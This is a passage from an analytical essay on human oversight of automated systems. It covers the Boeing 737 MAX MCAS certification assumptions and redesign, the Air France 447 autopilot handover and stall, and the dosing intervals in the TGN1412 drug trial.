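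Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to handle almost every unwanted activation correctly. If these activations happened as often as a major rating permits, once in 100,000 hours, crews could mishandle no more than one in 10,000 (10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴) to keep the resulting crashes down to one in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and nobody tests pilots on that scale.

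Boeing relied on assumptions instead. The NTSB lists four of them:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the ordinary way, without a special procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot immediately reduces any extra control force by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
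- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they matched the FAA's regulations and guidance. The third comes almost word for word from an FAA flight-test guide. The guide's rationale was that heavy control forces would not last long because the pilot would trim them away immediately, but the pilots of Ethiopian 302 had to keep pulling on the control column for two and a half minutes.

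In 2019, Boeing explained to the NTSB why it had thought these assumptions held for MCAS. It expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column. It thought they could return to level flight with either the column or the trim, and would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS stopped after ten seconds at most, so its movement wasn't continuous. The column was also not always enough to return to level flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a newspaper account of Indonesia's final report. According to that account, investigators in a simulator found the column too heavy to move after two activations that nobody had countered.

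### What Boeing tested in the simulator

Boeing checked its ratings with pilots in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to an unwanted activation regardless of its cause, so it did not simulate a false reading from a vane.

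This reduced the testing needed, since one experiment could stand in for every fault that might set off MCAS. It works as long as the fault has no other effects that the pilots would notice. But a false high reading also activated the stick shaker and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer movement without the fault behind it, so pilots had only that movement to diagnose. The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also omitted the fault's other effects.

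The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. It did not attribute this to Boeing alone. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly, partly on condition that the manufacturers had designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. A separate regulation required warnings that crews could understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several came at once, but manufacturers had no clear direction on how to allow for multiple warnings when estimating pilots' responses.

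Regulators had long known about this weakness. FAA researchers warned in 1996 that the secondary warnings from a major failure could make it hard for crews to identify the failure. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study found no way to estimate how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB suspected that manufacturers had made similar assumptions about other airliners, and its recommendations covered those too.

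### Four seconds and ten seconds

One of Boeing's own tests had given it reason to doubt that pilots would react quickly. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator runs in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, a tightening turn flown at a high angle of attack. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result "catastrophic", because the crew could no longer stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

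Boeing recorded both reaction times in an internal document on the requirements for MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found six versions, written between 2015 and 2018, and all of them gave four seconds as typical and more than ten as catastrophic. The last dates from June 2018, when the MAX had been carrying passengers for a year. At least four Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf prepared, reviewed, approved or received these versions.

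The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA about the ten-second result, and Boeing could not find a record of sharing the documents. No regulation specifically required Boeing to share them. The MAX's chief project engineer and its general manager told the committee they had not known about the result. The chief project engineer had also approved MCAS without knowing that it used only one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

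The ten-second figure is limited evidence because it comes from one pilot in a wind-up turn, a demanding manoeuvre that airliners do not normally fly with passengers aboard. Boeing rated a runaway in this manoeuvre as hazardous, one step more severe than the major rating it gave to an unwanted activation in normal flight, so the test didn't prove the major rating wrong. But one of the two pilots in the email took more than twice the typical time, even with no false stall warning or disagreeing instruments to distract him.

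The hazardous rating depended on teamwork and on pilots being trained to recognise the runaway. In his email, the engineer had asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should treat the failure as catastrophic because some would be too slow. Boeing later had MCAS removed from the manuals, so pilots did not have that knowledge.

The four-second expectation was not well founded either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an examination of the MAX's certification by a group of aviation regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure. It also reported that pilots in accidents can take much longer than the guidance suggests.

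In service, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would interrupt it after about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds would react only after MCAS had finished a full activation of 2.5 degrees and the trim wheel had stopped turning. By the NTSB's timing, the captain of Ethiopian 302 first pressed his trim switch about 12 seconds after MCAS started.

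### A larger MCAS and a shorter manual

Boeing's first version of MCAS for the MAX could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. It was meant for high speeds, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force, the load that pilots feel in a tight turn, were high. A false reading from an angle-of-attack vane alone would not have set it off in a gentle climb.

Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it no longer checked the g-force, and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) explains that a control surface has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Pilots assessed the extended version in a motion simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged,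 according to the NTSB.

Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which it had adapted from the 767 airliner. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, acted only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

Some Boeing engineers also questioned the MAX version of MCAS. In December 2015, one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. In June 2016, a test pilot flying slowly found that MCAS kept undoing his trim, and the same engineer asked for a closer look. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue. The answer was that they probably weren't, although a pilot might fight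 MCAS and end up badly out of trim over time.

Participants in a meeting on 22 June 2016 decided against redesigning MCAS to handle false readings. According to the minutes, other systems such as the stick shaker would also react to a false reading, and MCAS was small in comparison. The participants seem to have worried less about MCAS because of the other warnings, although those warnings would also make it harder to notice. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated MCAS activations no worse than a single one. It had recorded their reasoning in an email, not in the formal certification documents.

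Boeing's managers approved the enlarged MCAS on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual because it operated far outside normal flight and crews would not notice it. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

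The training rules gave Boeing a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. US regulators sort the extra training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft into five levels, from A to E. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than level B, which pilots can complete through lectures or a computer course, without a simulator. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The participants planned to present it outside the company as an addition to the older speed trim function.

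Boeing says in its defence that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, described it as new, and shared its extension to low speeds. FAA staff also saw the enlarged version operate in test flights. This is compatible with the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which found that the FAA had information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to unconnected groups, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the enlarged version. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

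The Democratic staff who wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report sometimes describe Boeing's conduct more harshly than the documents require. They concede that they could not tell whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, testified that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without burdening them with system details. This is a reasonable rule for many systems, but Boeing expected pilots to be the human circuit-breaker for MCAS and had left most of them unaware that it existed.

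### The dispute over the crews

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both emphasised the pilots' role. Muilenburg partly blamed crews who had not completely followed procedures, according to a press report that the committee cites. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause of the Ethiopian crash, but it argued in its comments on the Ethiopian final report that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force at the time.

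There is good evidence that the Ethiopian crew's actions contributed to the crash. One Lion Air crew landed safely with less information than the Ethiopian pilots had. The Ethiopian crew also left the engines at high power, although the runaway-stabilizer checklist required them to disconnect the autothrottle. The FAA's directive after the first crash required crews to leave the stabilizer trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight, but the Ethiopian pilots appear to have moved them back.

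The directive noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before they cut the power to the stabilizer trim motor, but it didn't make this an essential step or explain how hard the aircraft might be to fly without it. The Ethiopian crew cut the power quickly, but the stabilizer was still far out of position when they did.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who testified for a society of human-factors specialists, considered the directive clearly insufficient. It gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not point specifically to MCAS and sent them to a checklist for a runaway, which looks different from an MCAS malfunction. It did not explain how MCAS used the sensor or require any training. Endsley thought this left pilots without an adequate mental model of what the system was doing and would do next.

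The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but removed the reference before issuing it. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, explained that a name that was not in the manuals might confuse crews in an emergency. The FAA wanted them to deal with a runaway stabilizer, not troubleshoot MCAS. Pilots under pressure need to know what to do more than why, and the directive may have helped the Ethiopian crew reach for the cutout switches. It could not help them much after that, when they needed to understand how MCAS responded to the trim switches.

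Boeing described MCAS to its customers in a message of 10 November 2018, three days after the directive. Airlines therefore had an explanation of the repeated activations four months before the second crash. But recognising the system in a cockpit full of alarms is much harder than reading about it on the ground.

Surprise also slows people. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified that the shock of a sudden crisis makes it harder for a pilot to analyse it and act. The committee also cites a 2016 dissertation from the University of North Dakota, which concluded that pilots take 30 to 60 seconds to regain their full mental abilities after being startled. If this is even roughly right, pilots who are expected to respond correctly within four seconds must do so while their thinking is still impaired.

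Much of the disagreement comes from two different questions. The NTSB's comments on Ethiopian 302 concern whether the crew could have saved the aircraft, and the recordings suggest that they could have. A hazard rating depends on how often crews in general will succeed. In 2019, the NTSB addressed this second question, finding that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed cut the motor's power only after several activations.

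Three flights are too few to calculate a success rate, but they make a very high one implausible. If crews handled this failure correctly 99% of the time, the chance that two or more of three independent crews would lose their aircraft is about three in 10,000. With a 90% success rate, it is still under 3%. These figures would be misleading if many other crews had handled the same failure without anyone hearing about it, but that seems unlikely for a fault that sets off the stick shaker for a whole flight.

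The evidence therefore supports criticism of some of the crews' actions, but it does not support Boeing's rating, because Boeing needed nearly every crew to respond correctly. The NTSB notes that experts generally agree designers should limit the consequences of human error. A second sensor would have helped pilots of every skill level.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020 with a different MCAS. Curran and colleagues summarise the main changes:

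- The software compares both vanes and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- If they differ by less, it takes the middle of three values: the left reading, the right reading and the value it last selected. With readings of 6 and 10 degrees and a previous value of 7, it would use 7.
- MCAS acts only once for each high-angle event.
- MCAS cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter with the control column.
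- A monitor in the flight control computer stops erroneous trim commands.

The comparison alone would have kept MCAS inactive on all three flights, since the vanes differed by far more than 5.5 degrees on each. The limit on MCAS's authority also makes the crew's job much easier, because it gives them more time to respond and reduces the time they need. Pulling back on the column, which most pilots do when the nose drops, should now be enough to keep the aircraft under control while they work out what is happening.

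The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a full simulator, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid. In the sessions, pilots face a false angle-of-attack reading and the warnings it triggers, and they practice turning the trim wheel by hand. In 2019, John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the committee that the company would put more information about the system in its manuals because it now understood that pilots wanted it.

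Curran and colleagues argue that the redesign leaves two problems. The first is that the two vanes can be wrong together. They are the same kind of sensor exposed to the same weather, so a single cause could make both give false readings that agree within 5.5 degrees, and the new software would accept them. Comparing identical sensors gives little protection against such a fault, though it would be much rarer than the faults that caused the crashes.

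The second problem is that Boeing moved priority from the software to the pilot. In the paper's simulation, a pilot pulls the nose up aggressively towards a stall. The old MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft recovered, with some loss of height. The new one acted only once, and the aircraft did not recover. The paper concludes that a fixed rule about who has control is a mistake, because either the pilot or the software can be wrong.

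This objection treats MCAS as a system for preventing stalls. Boeing said its purpose was to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack, and the stick shaker warns pilots of a stall. The simulation also used scripted pilots and a version of MCAS that Curran and colleagues rebuilt from public information. They also write, incorrectly, that pilots had no switch to cut off the original system's control of the stabilizer; the cutout switches did this.

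Their analysis of timing is still useful. It compares the time needed with a deadline set by the aircraft's height or by the next activation. They estimate 18 turns of the trim wheel for each degree of stabilizer movement and 11 seconds between activations. To undo 2.5 degrees by hand in that time, a pilot would have to make about four turns a second (18 × 2.5 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1). Using the Ethiopian investigators' figure of 15 turns, the rate is still 3.4 a second. Nobody could sustain either rate for long. A real crew could avoid this by using electric trim, or by cutting the motor's power to prevent the next activation, but the calculation shows that the wheel is a poor substitute for electric trim when the stabilizer is far out of position.

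Curran and colleagues propose an alternative called SA-MCAS. It uses two methods to estimate the angle of attack from other measurements, and discards any vane reading that disagrees with the estimate. If no reliable reading is left, it does nothing. Otherwise it can act against the pilot's input when the data indicate a stall. They report that it made safer control decisions in simulation than either of Boeing's versions. The extra source of data seems to be the stronger part of the proposal. Simulation alone cannot provide enough confidence in the estimates to let software overrule pilots again.

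### New rules for certification and warnings

The redesigned MCAS fixed one system, but other manufacturers could still make the same assumptions about pilots. In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Boeing should revise any MAX safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct action by pilots, so that it considers every warning they might face, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
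2. Manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners should do the same.
3. The FAA should alert foreign regulators to the second recommendation.
4. It should develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. It should write those methods into its regulations and guidance.
6. It should develop design standards for equipment that makes clear to pilots which failure to deal with first.
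7. It should require airliners to have that equipment.

Unlike the NTSB, Congress can compel the FAA to act. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 called for safety assessments that consider the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. It also required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

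The Act also barred the FAA from approving a new airliner type after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system helped the crew decide what to deal with first. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached. To comply, they would have needed a different warning system from the rest of the family, and Boeing argued that mixing the two systems would create new risks.

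Congress exempted both versions in December 2022 and attached two conditions that apply to the whole MAX family. The aircraft must have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data, which addresses the problem of two vanes failing together. Curran and colleagues noted in 2024 that Boeing had yet to add such a source. Pilots must also have a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which would have let the Ethiopian captain turn off the false stall warning. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to modify the aircraft they already fly.

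In August 2024, the FAA published revised rules on system safety assessments, aimed largely at hidden faults that leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur from tests and service records, but it is harder to estimate how often a startled crew will choose the right checklist. That takes experiments that reproduce the original fault and every warning it sets off.

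## Air France 447: an autopilot that handed over when its sensors failed

MCAS kept acting on a false reading, and the pilots had to stop it. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot instead disconnected when the aircraft's airspeed readings stopped agreeing with one another, and the pilots took over, as Airbus had intended. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. Its engines had worked normally, and the ice that set off the handover had cleared from the speed sensors in about a minute.

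### What triggered the handover

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, all heated. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, explains how ice can still block them. In some high clouds, ice crystals collect inside a tube faster than the heater can clear them, which lowers the pressure and therefore the indicated speed. No ice forms on the outside of the probe, and the blockage usually lasts a minute or two.

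Airbus's flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings and reject one that strays too far from the others. If the remaining two then disagree too much, or if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the controls change to a mode called alternate law. The autopilot separately disconnects if it has fewer than two valid sources. On flight 447, both happened within about two seconds of the first false reading.

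In normal law, the A330's usual mode, a pilot can pull the side-stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft, because the computers limit the angle of attack. Alternate law removes that protection, so the pilot can stall the aircraft, and a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall" as a warning. The version of alternate law that engaged on flight 447 also changed how the aircraft responded to sideways movements of the stick, so it handled differently from what the pilots were used to.

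### From the handover to the sea

The captain had left for his rest period eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The other co-pilot had 6,547, including 4,479 on type. The BEA gives these times, in UTC:

| Time | Seconds since handover | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects and the right-hand co-pilot takes control |
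| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously at about 37,500 feet |
| about 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
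| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 2:11:45 | 100 | The stall warning stops while the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| about 2:12:17 | 132 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon returns |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft had been cruising at 35,000 feet with its nose 2.5 degrees above the horizon. The flying pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds of taking over, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, which slowed the climb but did not stop it.

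When the continuous stall warning began, the flying pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. At that height, the engines could not supply enough thrust to make up for the extra drag. The stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack was passing 40 degrees.

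The crew had at least 55 seconds after the handover to recover, because lowering the nose could still have brought the aircraft back within its limits nine seconds into that warning. The BEA considers that recovery then became uncertain, and perhaps impossible, as the pilot kept the stick back or neutral. A crew that understood the problem would have had enough time, since the correct movement takes a second or two.

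The stall warning became misleading during the fall. Its designers had made it ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at such low speeds and could cause false alarms. But the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots in flight, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Holding the nose high could keep it quiet. This pattern could discourage a pilot from recovering correctly, though nobody can tell how much it influenced this crew.

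### What the pilots were left to work out

An alarm and a red message alerted the crew that the autopilot had disconnected. Other messages indicated the loss of automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. No message indicated unreliable airspeed, although the check that triggered alternate law was designed to detect faults such as several probes icing over at once. The pilots had to infer the cause from the speed displays and the messages about its consequences.

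Within eleven seconds of the handover, the monitoring co-pilot had called out the loss of the speeds, and the flying pilot agreed. The next step was the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which tells pilots to switch off the automatic aids and set a known combination of nose angle and thrust, but neither pilot mentioned it. The monitoring co-pilot instead read out the messages, which gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thought this might lead a crew to fear flying too fast, and a pilot who fears that may raise the nose.

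On this version of the A330, the false drop in speed caused by the ice also changed the altitude calculation, so the flying pilot's display probably showed a loss of about 300 feet and a descent of about 600 feet a minute. Neither was real, and he may have pulled back to correct them. The ice also cut short the first stall warning. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, and with all three Mach readings falsely low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. According to the BEA, the warning should have continued for another two seconds and then sounded for two more. The blocked probes therefore caused several problems at once, as the faulty vanes did on the 737 MAX.

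Some of the automatic aids came back without any action by the crew. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows pilots how to steer towards a target, disappeared and returned several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, it returned with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute and indicated a slight nose-up correction. Under the procedure, the crew would have switched it off.

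The monitoring co-pilot had little chance of seeing his colleague's stick inputs, because each pilot has a separate side-stick that the other cannot easily watch, and it was dark outside. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the handover and the continuous stall warning, and no one cancelled it. The BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload fail to notice alarms, especially when the sound conflicts with what they see. It could not rule out that the pilots never identified the stall warning.

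### Practice, surprise and startle

Each of the three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed once in an A330 simulator, and the most recent of these sessions was four months before the crash. Air France and Airbus had set the exercise just after take-off because errors near the ground are the most dangerous. The simulated aircraft stayed in normal law, no alarm sounded, and some Air France pilots recalled that no fault messages appeared. The pilots had therefore practised the procedure for a fault that looked very different from the one over the Atlantic.

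The pilots had practised even less for a stall in cruise. Their airline training covered only the approach to a stall at low altitude, as a demonstration on the smaller A320, and refresher sessions did not repeat it. An Airbus training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because normal law prevented them, but this reasoning does not hold once the aircraft leaves normal law. Long-haul work gave the pilots few chances to make up for this lack of practice. In the previous six months, the flying pilot had logged 368 hours and 16 landings.

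Bainbridge had predicted that operators would lose manual skill in this way, but Casner (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. The thinking that manual flight requires, however, seemed to depend on how actively they had been supervising the automation. These findings fit the crew's difficulty in working out what had happened better than they fit the flying pilot's large, abrupt stick movements, though he was flying in thin air and an unfamiliar mode.

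Startle is the brief jolt that follows a sudden event. Surprise comes from finding that events don't match what one expected, and it can last much longer. The flying pilot took the controls almost immediately but lost time understanding the problem, although startle and surprise are usually discussed as causes of slow reactions. The BEA points out that a well-rehearsed response needs only a familiar cue, while a person who has misunderstood the situation has to discard that understanding and build a new one. That takes time and attention, and this pilot was also trying to keep the wings level.

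Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether training prepares pilots for this. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013) describes their experiment, in which 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and a sudden wind change near the ground. The pilots met each emergency both in the familiar training setting and in a less predictable one. They responded appropriately and much alike in the familiar setting, but their responses in the less predictable one were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) connects the experiment with fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied what they had learned.

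The same pilots flew both versions, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the difference. They could carry out the recovery but had trouble recognising when to use it. Eighteen pilots are too few to estimate how often airline crews would fail in service. The comparison may also understate the problem, because pilots in a simulator experiment expect something to go wrong.

### Crew error, or design and training

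The first evidence against the crew is a BEA simulation. The BEA calculated that if the flying pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. His own inputs caused most of the climb. The BEA could explain his first pull by startle, turbulence and a false indication that the aircraft had lost altitude. It could not determine why he kept pulling, but it offers several possible reasons, including a plan he had discussed before the handover to climb out of the cloud.

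Earlier crews had handled similar failures better. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and similar A340s. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and every crew later re-engaged it. Apart from some deliberate descents, altitudes varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, so flight 447's sustained climb was unusual.

The rest of the crew's behaviour was not unusual. None of the 13 crews appears to have applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine of those cases, and in a wider set of 17 reports many crews tended to regard it as inconsistent with the situation. In 2003, the pilots of another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, had also reacted to iced probes by pulling hard on their sticks. But they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft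 stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

These flights ended safely because the crews left the aircraft roughly as it was until the ice melted, and there is no sign that the procedure Airbus relied on helped. Thirteen good outcomes are also weak evidence of safety. Even if crews lost the aircraft one time in five, 13 flights in a row would end safely about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

Air France found such cases more reassuring than it should have. Between May 2008 and March 2009 it received nine reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise, seven of which mentioned the stall warning. After interviewing most of the pilots, it concluded in autumn 2008 that flight safety was not immediately at risk. A bulletin to crews that November described the incidents but did not repeat the procedure. When the airline questioned the procedure, Airbus replied that pilots needed to perform the memorised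 actions in it only when safety was compromised, which Airbus did not consider to be the case in cruise. Air France decided in April 2009 to replace the probes. The first new ones arrived six days before the crash, but the aircraft that crashed still had the old type.

The evidence suggests that design and training explain most of the crew's misunderstanding, since so many others had misread the same signs. They explain the long pull on the stick less fully. As with MCAS, regulators had assumed the competence the design relied on. When the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rated failures, it assumed that crews had basic handling skills and the training to apply the procedures, but it did not examine the exercises that individual airlines would run.

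French courts have disagreed about how far this makes the companies responsible. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). On 21 May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge criticised the earlier ruling for overlooking the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Both companies said they would appeal. The judge's criticism is well founded, but "solely" goes further than the BEA's findings, which include the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash.

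### What changed afterwards

The BEA issued 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, on topics from search and rescue to cockpit design. It asked for regular practice in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude, and for a review of how stall warnings behave at very low measured speeds. It also asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, which the crew of flight 447 did not have.

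AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) notes that the crash led to new rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training. Within months of the accident, EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of probe fitted to flight 447. In 2013, largely in response to a different stall accident, the FAA adopted a rule requiring airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators. This training fills a gap in what the crew of flight 447 had learned. But Casner's experiment suggests that pilots who know a stall is coming will practise the recovery and get little practice in recognising when they need it.

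## Stopping rules in first-in-human drug trials: TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

The pilots of flight 447 had about a minute to save their aircraft. Doctors who run drug trials often have hours or days, and they can get close to a safe state by withholding the next dose. Although people run these trials, a trial is like an autopilot in that it follows a planned procedure until it reaches a limit at which people are supposed to stop it.

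In London in March 2006, an experimental antibody called TGN1412 put six healthy men in intensive care within a day. In Rennes in January 2016, a compound called BIA 10-2474 killed one healthy volunteer and injured four others. The London dosing schedule gave the investigators almost no chance to stop after the first sign of trouble. In Rennes, the investigators had a whole night to stop the trial after the first sign of trouble, but they gave the remaining volunteers another dose the next morning.

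### How the dose goes up

A first-in-human trial usually begins with healthy volunteers. Investigators start with a dose far below what animals have tolerated and raise it in steps, a method called dose escalation. Each step has its own group of volunteers, called a cohort. Some members receive a placebo, an inactive substitute, for comparison, because healthy people get headaches and upset stomachs even without the drug.

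A cautious trial uses sentinel dosing, in which one or two people are dosed before the rest of the cohort, often one with the drug and the other with placebo. After each cohort, a safety committee reviews the results and decides whether to raise the dose. The protocol, the trial's written plan, also contains stopping rules, the conditions under which dosing or enrolment must pause or end. The company developing the drug proposes all of this, and a regulator and an ethics committee must approve it.

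### TGN1412 and the ten-minute interval

TGN1412 stimulates T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system. The German company TeGenero developed it to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, tested it in a unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital. The starting dose was 1/500 of the dose that monkeys had tolerated.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the TGN1412 protocol planned four cohorts of eight volunteers, each with six people on the drug and two on placebo, at doses rising from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Before anyone received the next dose, the investigators had to observe the current cohort for 14 days and a safety board had to agree. Within a cohort, however, all eight volunteers would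 receive their infusions on the same morning.

The infusions started ten minutes apart, beginning at 8 a.m. on 13 March. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men on the drug developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion, with a median of 60 minutes. All six had back pain at about the same time, and their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

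The number of people exposed before anyone can react depends on two times. Let L be the delay between a dose and the first sign of harm, and D the interval between one volunteer and the next. By the time the first volunteer shows a sign, the number of people who have received a dose is about

L/D + 1,

rounded down to a whole number. The extra one is the first volunteer. With L at 50 minutes and D at 10, six people have had their infusion. With the median of 60 minutes, the figure is seven, and with 90 minutes it is ten, which is more than the whole cohort. The Royal Statistical Society's account puts the sixth administration of TGN1412 at 9 a.m., an hour after the first. Every man who was going to receive the drug had therefore received it by the time a typical first headache would have started.

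A headache may not be enough to stop a trial, because people on placebo get headaches too. A fall in blood pressure is much harder to dismiss, but it came later. The table shows how many of the eight volunteers would have received an infusion before each sign appeared in the first volunteer, for different intervals between infusions.

| Interval between volunteers | Before a headache at 60 minutes | Before a fall in blood pressure at 240 minutes |
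|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1 |

With a 24-hour interval, the formula gives 60/1,440 + 1 ≈ 1.04 for the headache, so only the first volunteer would have been exposed. If he had received placebo, the next man would have fallen ill a day later, and the total would still have been one. In practice the interval has to be longer than L, because somebody needs time to recognise the reaction and decide to stop.

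It was possible to see before the trial that ten minutes was too short. The protocol listed a "cytokine storm", a flood of signalling molecules from activated immune cells, as a theoretical possibility within the first few hours after infusion, according to The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. If "a few hours" means three, the formula gives 19 people, more than twice the size of the cohort. Yet the UK regulator's medical assessor did not query the interval, nor did the ethics committee query the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

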